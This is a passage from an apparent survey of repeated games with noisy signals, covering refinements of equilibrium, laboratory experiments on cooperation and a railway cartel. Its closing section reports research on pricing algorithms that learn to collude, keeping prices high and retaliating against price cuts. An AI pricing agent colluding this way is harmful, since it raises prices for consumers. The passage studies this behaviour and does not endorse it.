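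In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson reached the opposite conclusion about larger groups, that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)", as their paper's title puts it. In their model, punishing someone also lowers the punisher's own payoff. A *moralistic* strategy complies with a rule, punishes anyone who doesn't, and punishes anyone who fails to punish. Suppose the rule is a ritual that lowers each member's payoff by 5 and benefits nobody, and that each member of a group of ten fines an offender 1. A lone member who skips the ritual saves 5 and loses 9 in fines. A lone member who performs it but never fines anyone avoids the small loss from fining, but also loses 9 if caught. If the population consists of moralists, neither type can spread while it is rare. The same fines would sustain a rule that helped everyone, and the argument gives no reason to expect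 one rule rather than the other.

The results differ because of how much newcomers lose by departing from the prevailing behaviour. Fudenberg and Maskin's newcomers can signal without loss, because their opponents can do nothing worse to them and they don't discount the future, so a lost month doesn't matter. Boyd and Richerson's newcomers are punished for every departure, and if they are rare they seldom share a group with anyone who would make the punishment worth bearing. A forecaster who relies on evolution therefore has to know whether people who want to change can find each other before the rest punish them. The hundred prisoners with dials are in the same situation as Boyd and Richerson's newcomers, as long as they follow the rule.

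### Strategies that survive ignorance

Players may not know exactly how patient they are or what future rounds will bring, so one way to narrow down the equilibria is to keep only those that don't depend on such knowledge. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* requires the same combination of strategies to remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ. This suits relationships of uncertain length. It also suits players that are groups, such as firms whose shareholders differ in patience, because all sufficiently patient members would approve of the same strategy.

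A player who randomises must be indifferent between the actions, and under this criterion must be indifferent at a whole range of values of δ. The difference between the payoffs from two actions is a sum of terms in 1, δ, δ² and so on, one for each round. Such a sum can be zero throughout a range only if every term is zero, including the one for the current round. With observed actions, players can therefore randomise only between actions that pay the same today. This weakens some punishments, as in this game:

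| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays M | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays T** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by mixing L and R equally. But R always gives player 2 a higher payoff than L, so player 2 will only mix them if a later reward is set for the exact value of δ. L and M both give player 2 a payoff of zero, so player 2 is willing to mix them without a later reward, and the harshest mixture of the two holds player 1 to 3/4. The folk theorem for observed actions still holds with 3/4 as the lower bound on player 1's payoff.

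The criterion removes more equilibria when monitoring is worse. In the partnership with observed actions it removes almost none, since grim trigger works at every δ of at least 1/3. With one noisy public result, the partners lose the small gain from secret shirking, and with independent private signals, the criterion leaves them only constant shirking.

An equilibrium can still give a poor payoff. Suppose partners with the usual noisy result set the coin's odds in the tolerant grim trigger for δ = 0.95. If their δ is actually 0.99, working is still optimal, but cooperation ends too often and each averages 0.32 instead of 1. A plan to shirk for eleven months after every bad month is an equilibrium at every δ from 0.99 upwards and gives between 0.95 and 0.98. Partners who know they are patient, but not how patient, would do better to agree on a fixed number of months of shirking.

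*Dynamic Incentives in Incompletely Specified Environments* (Carroll 2021, published in Econometrica in 2026) drops the assumption that players know which game they will play next. In every round, one of several stage games arrives and everyone sees it, but nobody knows how likely each game is in future rounds. Strategies must form a subgame-perfect equilibrium for every possible sequence of games. Carroll calls this an *ex post perfect equilibrium*.

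In Carroll's main example, a firm sells to new customers each round in one of two markets. The customers see its past behavior and care only about their own purchase. This table gives the firm's payoff for each outcome that customers would go along with, and in brackets what it would get by its best departure:

| | High quality, high price | Low quality, some customers still pay | Firm sabotages its product, nobody pays |
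|---|---|---|---|
| **Market A** | 4 (6) | 3 (3) | −2 (0) |
| **Market B** | 5 (6) | 4 (4) | −3 (0) |

If the market is always A, the firm can sustain high quality when δ is at least 1/3. After any lapse it has to sabotage its own product for one round, and the punishment restarts if it refuses. If the market is always B, the same plan works when δ is at least 3/8. But if either market may arrive in any round, high quality is impossible when δ is below 3/7. Suppose the market is B when the punishment is due and the firm expects A in every later round. Refusing to sabotage gains the firm 3, and it can lose at most 4 in each later round, so it can be deterred from refusing only if 4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3. Without sabotage, the worst threat is low quality, which in market B lowers the firm's payoff by 1 a round and is too weak to prevent a lapse when δ is below 1/2. So at a δ of 0.4, customers could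 trust the firm in either market if they were sure which one would arrive, but not if they were unsure.

Carroll's method finds the largest gap between reward and punishment that some pair of equilibria guarantees, whatever games come later. A plan is workable if the accumulated reward due for resisting past temptations never exceeds that gap. A plan that fails this test is not an ordinary equilibrium under some beliefs about the future, provided that players may be averse to unknown odds. Players who assign ordinary probabilities to future games can sometimes sustain more plans by using different punishments for different beliefs.

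The method works only with one long-lived player and a public coin, so it doesn't cover the partnership or a cartel. Another kind of uncertainty narrows the equilibria much less. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2008), in *Perfect Public Ex-Post Equilibria of Repeated Games with Uncertain Outcomes*, let players be unsure of the payoffs and of what the public signals mean, but keep both fixed over time. If players can learn enough from the signals, a folk theorem holds again, and many equilibria remain.

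### Equilibria that nobody can find

Players can't follow an equilibrium they can't work out. The folk theorem seems to make finding one easy, because almost any outcome will do if a threat supports it. With two players it is easy, because a standard optimisation method quickly finds each player's minmax payoff and the rest of the construction is routine.

*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2008) shows that once there is a third player, finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium of a repeated game is as hard as finding one in a two-player one-shot game. That one-shot problem is among the hardest in the class PPAD, so a fast general method for the repeated game would give a fast randomised method for the whole class. The paper also concludes that in games with three or more players, no fast learning rule can in general be a best reply to others who use it.

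Threats are harder to compute with three players because two punishers have to randomise separately. Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose left or right, and player 3 guesses a side and loses 1 if both chose it. Player 3 loses 1/2 on average if players 1 and 2 share a secret coin and always choose the same side, but only 1/4 if each tosses a separate coin. Finding the best secret coin is the same kind of easy optimisation as with two players. With separate coins, the probabilities to be chosen multiply each other, and no such simple method applies.

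Joseph Halpern, Rafael Pass and Lior Seeman replied in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* by modelling players as programs with memory and limited computing time. Two punishers can then agree on their moves by exchanging encrypted messages through their visible actions. The third player sees the messages but can't decode them in time, so the punishers have the equivalent of a secret coin. On the standard assumption that public-key encryption is secure, they give a fast method for finding an approximate equilibrium, including one that meets a version of subgame perfection for such players. Their approach doesn't narrow down the equilibria, because it gives players more ways to punish. It also doesn't answer the point about learning, because the method computes all three players' strategies together and then gives each player their own.

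## What people and firms do in repeated games with noise

Risk dominance, renegotiation and evolutionary arguments favor different equilibria, and laboratory experiments can show which ones people play. The experimenter sets the payoffs and signals, pays subjects according to their earnings in the game, and uses a random draw after each round to decide whether the game continues. The probability of continuing serves as the discount factor δ. Each repeated game is called a *match*, and when one ends, subjects start another with a new partner.

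### Cooperation when actions are visible

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the choices of 2,415 subjects in 15 studies of the prisoner's dilemma with observed actions. They estimated how cooperation depends on the payoffs and on δ at each level of experience. They then calculated what this implies for payoffs that are, apart from their scale, those of the partnership. These are the predicted shares of players who cooperate in the first round:

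| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First match** | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| **Seventh match** | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| **Fifteenth match** | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to δ, so early experiments, in which subjects played only one match under each set of conditions, found that repetition had little effect. With practice, people learn to cooperate when δ is high and to defect when it is low. Experience changes their behavior little when δ is 0.5, the risk-dominance threshold for the partnership.

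By the seventh match, 49 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round when mutual cooperation was an equilibrium outcome, and 14 per cent when it was not. Dal Bó and Fréchette had found in their 2011 experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, that cooperation fell to low levels with experience when no equilibrium supported it. A cooperative equilibrium therefore seems to be necessary for cooperation to stay common among experienced players, at least when they see each other's actions, but it is far from sufficient. When cooperation was an equilibrium outcome but not risk dominant, subjects cooperated about as often as they do in one-shot games.

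Risk dominance isn't sufficient for cooperation either. Two of the pooled experiments used a δ of 7/8, and cooperation was risk dominant in both. In the first round of the seventh match, 86 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first experiment and about a third in the second. The second had the payoffs of the partnership, up to scale, except that a lone worker lost 7 instead of 1. For cooperation to be worthwhile there, a player must be at least 35 per cent sure that the other will use grim trigger rather than always defect, compared with 5 per cent in the first experiment. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it is worthwhile even for players who strongly doubt that the other will cooperate. The confidence that cooperation requires is therefore a better predictor than whether cooperation is risk dominant.

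Luck also affects whether subjects cooperate. They were 6 percentage points more likely to start the next match by cooperating if the last one had happened to last 15 rounds rather than 5, and 12 points more likely if their last partner had started by cooperating. The partner's choice is some evidence of what other people in the room will do, but a subject who knows δ learns nothing from the length of a past match. Two groups with the same payoffs and the same δ can therefore move towards different equilibria.

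Experimenters usually estimate which strategies subjects use by drawing up a list and finding the shares that best explain the observed choices, allowing for mistakes. In 15 of 17 sets of conditions, always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together accounted for most of the play. Tit-for-tat is popular even though it is usually not subgame perfect. Very few people used the strategy of cooperating only if both players did the same thing last time, which survived Fudenberg and Maskin's evolutionary argument.

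### What happens as the signal gets noisier

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, tested how cooperation changes as a public signal gets noisier. Their 240 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a δ of 0.9. After each round, both players saw a number that averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had, plus random noise. The experimenters told subjects their earnings only at the end of a match, so that payoffs would reveal nothing beyond this number.

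In the table, mutual defection gives each player a payoff of 0 and mutual cooperation gives 1. The middle column shows the highest payoff in any strongly symmetric equilibrium based on the public signal.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Highest equilibrium payoff | Average payoff of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0.85 |
| **1.4** | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| **5.7** | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| **14.1** | 0 | 0.47 |
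| **No signal at all** | 0 | 0.27 |
| **New partner every round** | 0 | 0.42 |

Payoffs were lower at higher noise levels, as the theory predicts. Over the session, they rose in the three treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium outcome and fell in the other three. By the last match, 85 per cent of subjects in the treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium outcome started by cooperating, against 41 per cent in the others.

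The theory fits payoff levels much less well. Subjects earned less than the best equilibrium payoff when the signal was good and more than it when the signal was poor. Equilibria in which the two players behave differently can't explain the excess, because subjects earned more than 0 even when they changed partners every round, and the only equilibrium then is to defect. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that mistakes may account for both gaps, since players who mean to cooperate most of the time usually err by defecting, and players who mean to defect usually err by cooperating. They could not fully explain why subjects cooperated less when they kept one partner and had no signal than when they changed partners every round.

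Subjects did not use the grim trigger that supports the highest equilibrium payoff. In every treatment with repeated partners and a signal except one, their behavior fitted a simpler rule: cooperate if the latest signal was above some cutoff and defect otherwise. This is the strategy of working after a good month and shirking after a bad one. In the experiment, it is an equilibrium for some cutoff as long as the standard deviation of the noise is below about 4.8. In the exceptional treatment, the standard deviation was 5.7, just above that limit.

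Noise reduced cooperation less in an experiment by Rojas (2012), which Dal Bó and Fréchette describe. The 158 subjects played the game as a market in which two sellers choose their output and demand varies at random. When subjects learned the state of demand, and could therefore work out what the other seller had done, they cooperated between 21 and 45 per cent of the time, depending on the payoffs and δ. When they didn't learn it, they cooperated between 24 and 34 per cent of the time. Cooperation was low even under good monitoring, so noise could not reduce it much.

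Random payoffs may affect people's behavior for reasons unrelated to monitoring. In Bereby-Meyer and Roth's *The speed of learning in noisy games*, players saw each other's past actions perfectly, but noisy payoffs made them much worse at learning to cooperate in the repeated game. When players met a new opponent every time, the noise increased cooperation because it also slowed them in learning to defect. In the standard theory, such noise has no effect if expected payoffs stay the same. Evans and Sesmero's *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner’s Dilemma* also finds that noisy payoffs reduce cooperation, but in that experiment the noise makes it harder to work out what the other player did. If cooperation falls after payoffs become noisier, the cause could therefore be worse evidence about the other player's actions, slower learning or both.

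### Slow to anger

The theory gives patient players a reason to overlook most bad signals, and people do overlook many of them. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 subjects at Harvard play a prisoner's dilemma with a δ of 7/8. In most sessions, each player's choice had a 1 in 8 chance of being reversed. Both players saw the resulting actions, but neither knew whether the other's was intended. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the other 3, 4, 5 or 8. The partnership's ratio of benefit to cost is 3, between the experiment's two highest ratios.

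When the ratio was 1.5, no equilibrium supported cooperation, and subjects cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds. They cooperated in 49 per cent at a ratio of 2, 61 per cent at 2.5 and 59 per cent at 4. In these three treatments, players kept cooperating after their partner's first defection 63 to 67 per cent of the time, versus 13 to 42 per cent in comparable games without errors.

Their strategies had much longer memories than tit-for-tat. Some subjects waited for two or three defections in a row before defecting briefly, and others waited as long before defecting for good. Even if both players always mean to cooperate, at least one defection appears in 23 per cent of rounds, so ordinary grim trigger would end cooperation after about 4 rounds on average, while a match lasts 8. Waiting for two such rounds in a row would extend cooperation to about 22 rounds, and waiting for three to about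 100.

At the highest ratio, the experimenters also varied the error rate:

| | No errors | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation in all rounds** | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| **Cooperation after a partner's first defection** | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| **Estimated share who always defect** | 7% | 5% | 23% |

An error rate of 1 in 16 did not reduce cooperation, because players became more tolerant. At 1 in 8, cooperation fell even though players were still more tolerant than in the game without errors. Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that players were somewhat more lenient at the lower error rate than at the higher one.

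Much of this behavior is not an equilibrium. A common strategy in the experiment was to defect only after the other player had defected twice in a row. An opponent can exploit it by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which never triggers the punishment, and Fudenberg and colleagues find that it is not an equilibrium in any of their treatments. Waiting for two bad rounds and then defecting forever is an equilibrium at the highest ratio, but only because of the errors. They make even a single defection risky, because an accidental defection in the next round could trigger the permanent punishment. Without errors, a player could defect once and go unpunished.

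No strategy had an estimated share above 30 per cent in any of the four main treatments, so players could not know which strategy they would face. Even at the highest ratio with frequent errors, 23 per cent of subjects seem to have defected in every round. Yet cooperative strategies earned more in the treatments with cooperative equilibria. Always defecting is a best reply for someone who expects others to do the same, and 11 matches may be too few to correct that belief. Fudenberg and colleagues take the variety of strategies as a sign that learning was incomplete.

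Risk dominance also seemed to predict cooperation poorly in the experiment. With tit-for-tat as the cooperative strategy, cooperation becomes the safer choice only when the ratio rises from 2 to 2.5, but cooperation increased most between 1.5 and 2. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed the data in *It's Payback Time* using a strategy they call Payback, which is similar to tit-for-tat but can be part of an equilibrium. Most of the support that the original analysis gave to tit-for-tat shifts to Payback, and risk dominance calculated with Payback explains the observed pattern. Dal Bó and Fréchette had warned that if researchers leave out a popular strategy, the estimates will assign its share to the closest strategy on the list. The finding that people use non-equilibrium strategies therefore depends partly on which strategies researchers include.

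Colin Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the experiment in 2016, according to the *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. Other studies found the same tolerance. Averaged over studies, cooperative strategies with more than two internal states, all of them lenient or forgiving, accounted for 15 per cent of play when players saw each other's actions and 51 per cent under noisy public signals.

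### Do people call off punishments?

Embrey, Fréchette and Stacchetti (2013) tested the idea that players will not carry out punishments they would both rather skip. In their experiment, which Dal Bó and Fréchette also describe, pairs chose how much effort to put into a joint project and saw only whether it succeeded, like the partners with one result a month. Before choosing, they could exchange preset messages to agree on a non-binding plan.

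The experimenters then added a medium level of effort. This made the harsher punishments needed for high effort no longer credible, so a renegotiation-proof equilibrium could sustain at most medium effort. Subjects rarely chose the medium level, so renegotiation-proofness failed to predict how hard they worked. It predicted punishments better, as subjects who cooperated were more likely to use forgiving strategies when it implied short punishments.

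### When players see different signals

Private signals make repeated games harder to analyse, and there is some evidence that they also make cooperation harder. In an experiment by Feinberg and Snyder (2002), the computer occasionally replaced both players' payoffs with a low number. Subjects who learned afterwards that this had happened cooperated in 68 per cent of rounds, and those who never learned it cooperated in 21 per cent. But only 16 people took part, and it is unclear whether cooperation was an equilibrium outcome in the game they played.

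Matsushima and Toyama (2011) tested a belief-free equilibrium directly. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that each player privately received a signal of the other's action, with a δ of 0.967. The signal was right 90 per cent of the time in some matches and 60 per cent in others. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 0.2 and raised the other's by 1.2, on a scale where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0.

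In the equilibrium they tested, a player cooperates more often after a good signal than after a bad one, by just enough to leave the other player indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Call this difference in probability *d*. Cooperating costs 0.2 now. If signals are right 90 per cent of the time, it raises the chance of a good signal by 0.8, and so raises the expected payoff in the next round by 0.8 × *d* × 1.2. Setting the cost equal to this gain times δ gives a *d* of 0.22. If signals are right only 60 per cent of the time, cooperating raises the chance of a good signal by 0.2, and *d* has to be 0.86.

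The subjects did the opposite and responded more strongly to the more accurate signals, as seems natural. They cooperated 51 percentage points more often after a good signal than after a bad one when signals were accurate, but only 17 points more often when they weren't. First-round cooperation was 78 per cent with the accurate signal and 44 per cent with the inaccurate one, and the latter is about what one would expect in a one-shot game with these payoffs.

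This is evidence against that equilibrium as a description of what people do, and it fits Barton's conjecture that punishments become more lenient as signals get worse. Subjects may still have been following some other equilibrium, since the analysis covered only responses to the latest signal.

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) gives the cleanest comparison of perfect, public and private monitoring. The experiment kept expected payoffs the same across all three, with a δ of 0.9 and noisy signals that were wrong 10 per cent of the time. In the last four matches, 65 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round when they saw each other's actions, 73 per cent when both saw the same noisy signals and 61 per cent when each saw only their own. Theorists took decades to show that cooperation with private signals could be an equilibrium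 outcome, but subjects cooperated almost as often with private signals as with public ones.

The theory easily allows this result. With these payoffs and independent errors, the belief-free equilibrium from the partnership would give players about 96 per cent of what they could gain from constant cooperation. But subjects seem to have used different strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that under private monitoring many subjects waited for two or three bad signals in a row and then defected for good. They were as slow to punish as players with public signals, but less willing to return to cooperation. A player who starts punishing because of private signals can't tell whether the other knows why, so it is harder for the two to return to cooperation at the same time.

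### A better signal that did not help

In Awaya and Krishna's theory of collusion, firms detect cheating when their sales stop moving together. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested whether people can use this kind of evidence. Their 144 subjects at the University of Konstanz played a prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.8. After each round, both players saw one signal about each of them, and each signal was wrong 20 per cent of the time.

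In one treatment the errors were always independent. In the other, the two signals were identical whenever both players had taken the same action, and independent otherwise. If both cooperated, they would see either two good signals or two bad ones, and they could ignore two bad ones. A mismatch proved that somebody had defected, although the signals still matched 32 per cent of the time when only one player defected.

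The experimenters calculated that cooperation requires a δ of 0.54 with matching signals and 0.81 with independent ones, so only the treatment with matching signals had a cooperative equilibrium. Yet subjects cooperated in 78 per cent of rounds with matching signals and 79 per cent with independent ones. In the last three matches, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points over the first five rounds with matching signals and by 9 with independent ones.

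Subjects did understand the better signal. An estimated 56 per cent used strategies that depended on whether the signals matched, and most of these defected for good after the first mismatch. With independent signals, an estimated 76 per cent cooperated whatever they saw. Because a mismatch was certain proof of defection, subjects had less room to give each other the benefit of the doubt and punished more. Some subjects defected in both treatments, so the harsher reaction lowered payoffs.

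The control treatment was a demanding comparison because its δ of 0.8 was barely below the threshold. Subjects could also chat for two minutes before each match, which may partly explain the tolerance. In an earlier experiment with independent signals, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found that cooperation was high after such chats but then declined steadily. In the newer experiment, most pairs agreed to cooperate, but almost nobody mentioned what would happen if the signals differed. The equilibrium requires both players to expect a punishment, which these players apparently inferred without discussing it.

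### The railway cartel

Outside the laboratory, economists rarely know which signal firms watch, such as a price, a market share or an industry total. Most empirical work on price wars has studied one cartel with unusually good records, the Joint Executive Committee. American railways used it to fix freight rates in the 1880s, before federal law banned such agreements.

In 1983 Robert Porter used statistics to separate weeks of cooperation from weeks of price war, and found that prices did switch between the two. He treated the timing of the wars as random, both there and in later work with Lung-Fei Lee. But in Green and Porter's model, low prices trigger wars that last a fixed time, so whether there is a war this week should depend on recent history. Later researchers allowed for that dependence. In 1994 Glenn Ellison tested the model on the same cartel. According to Aoyagi and Fréchette,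 his results support some parts of the model and contradict others.

Ellison found several factors that helped trigger price wars, as the model requires. He also estimated that prices in normal times were close to the monopoly level, whereas earlier estimates had put them nearer to the one-shot equilibrium price. But the estimated risk of a war was too small to deter a railway from cheating, and he found evidence of secret price cuts, which should never happen in Green and Porter's equilibrium.

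These two failures are consistent with each other, since weak deterrence should lead to some cheating. They also weaken the model's most striking claim, that firms start price wars although they know nobody has cheated. If some railways did cut rates secretly, a railway that lost traffic had reason to suspect cheating. The data support the idea that occasional price wars accompany high prices, but evidence from one cartel can't show how often other industries behave this way.

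### Programs that learn to price

Since about 2020, economists have asked whether pricing software might learn to collude without being told to. The standard experiment uses *Q-learning*, in which a program keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random.

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed in 2020 that two such programs, each seeing the other's past prices, learned to charge more than the one-shot equilibrium price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. In 2021 the same group tested the programs in a market based on Green and Porter's, where the programs saw only a noisy price. Given enough time to learn, they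 still colluded. Low prices, whether caused by a deviation or weak demand, set off price wars that were harshest at the start and then faded.

These price wars resemble the equilibria of the theory, but high prices alone are not evidence of punishment. Suppose two programs play the partnership and keep no record of past months except their average payoffs from working and from shirking. If they happen to have worked in the same months and shirked in the others, each will have recorded 2 for working and 0 for shirking. Both will therefore go on working, although neither can threaten the other. Cooperation would end if each program shirked alone often enough to learn that doing so yields 3.

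John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes simulated pricing programs that gave no weight to future profit (δ = 0), so no threat could influence them. Programs that learned only from the prices they had charged could still end up near the monopoly price, while programs that also calculated what other prices would have earned ended up at competitive prices. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin likewise traced seemingly collusive results in their simulations to too little experimentation.

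The two sides of this dispute partly describe different programs. The forced price cuts in Calvano and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that their programs had learned to retaliate. The results at a δ of 0 are equally good evidence that high prices don't require retaliation. An authority that sees high prices therefore has to examine how rivals' software responds to a price cut before concluding that a folk-theorem equilibrium sustains them.

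*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares how often Q-learning programs and human subjects cooperate in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, and how they punish. A 2023 version reported that largely the same factors raise cooperation for both, but that the programs cooperated less than people when cooperation was very risky or was not an equilibrium outcome. This fits with the monograph *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which explains that players who learn independently, with some noise in their choices, tend to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium rather than the one that gives everyone the highest payoff.

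Language models can communicate, unlike simple pricing programs. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. Some could chat with it before every round and others only before the first round of each match. People cooperated with it at a high rate. The comparison group of 108 people had played each other in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, so the two groups differ in more than the type of partner.
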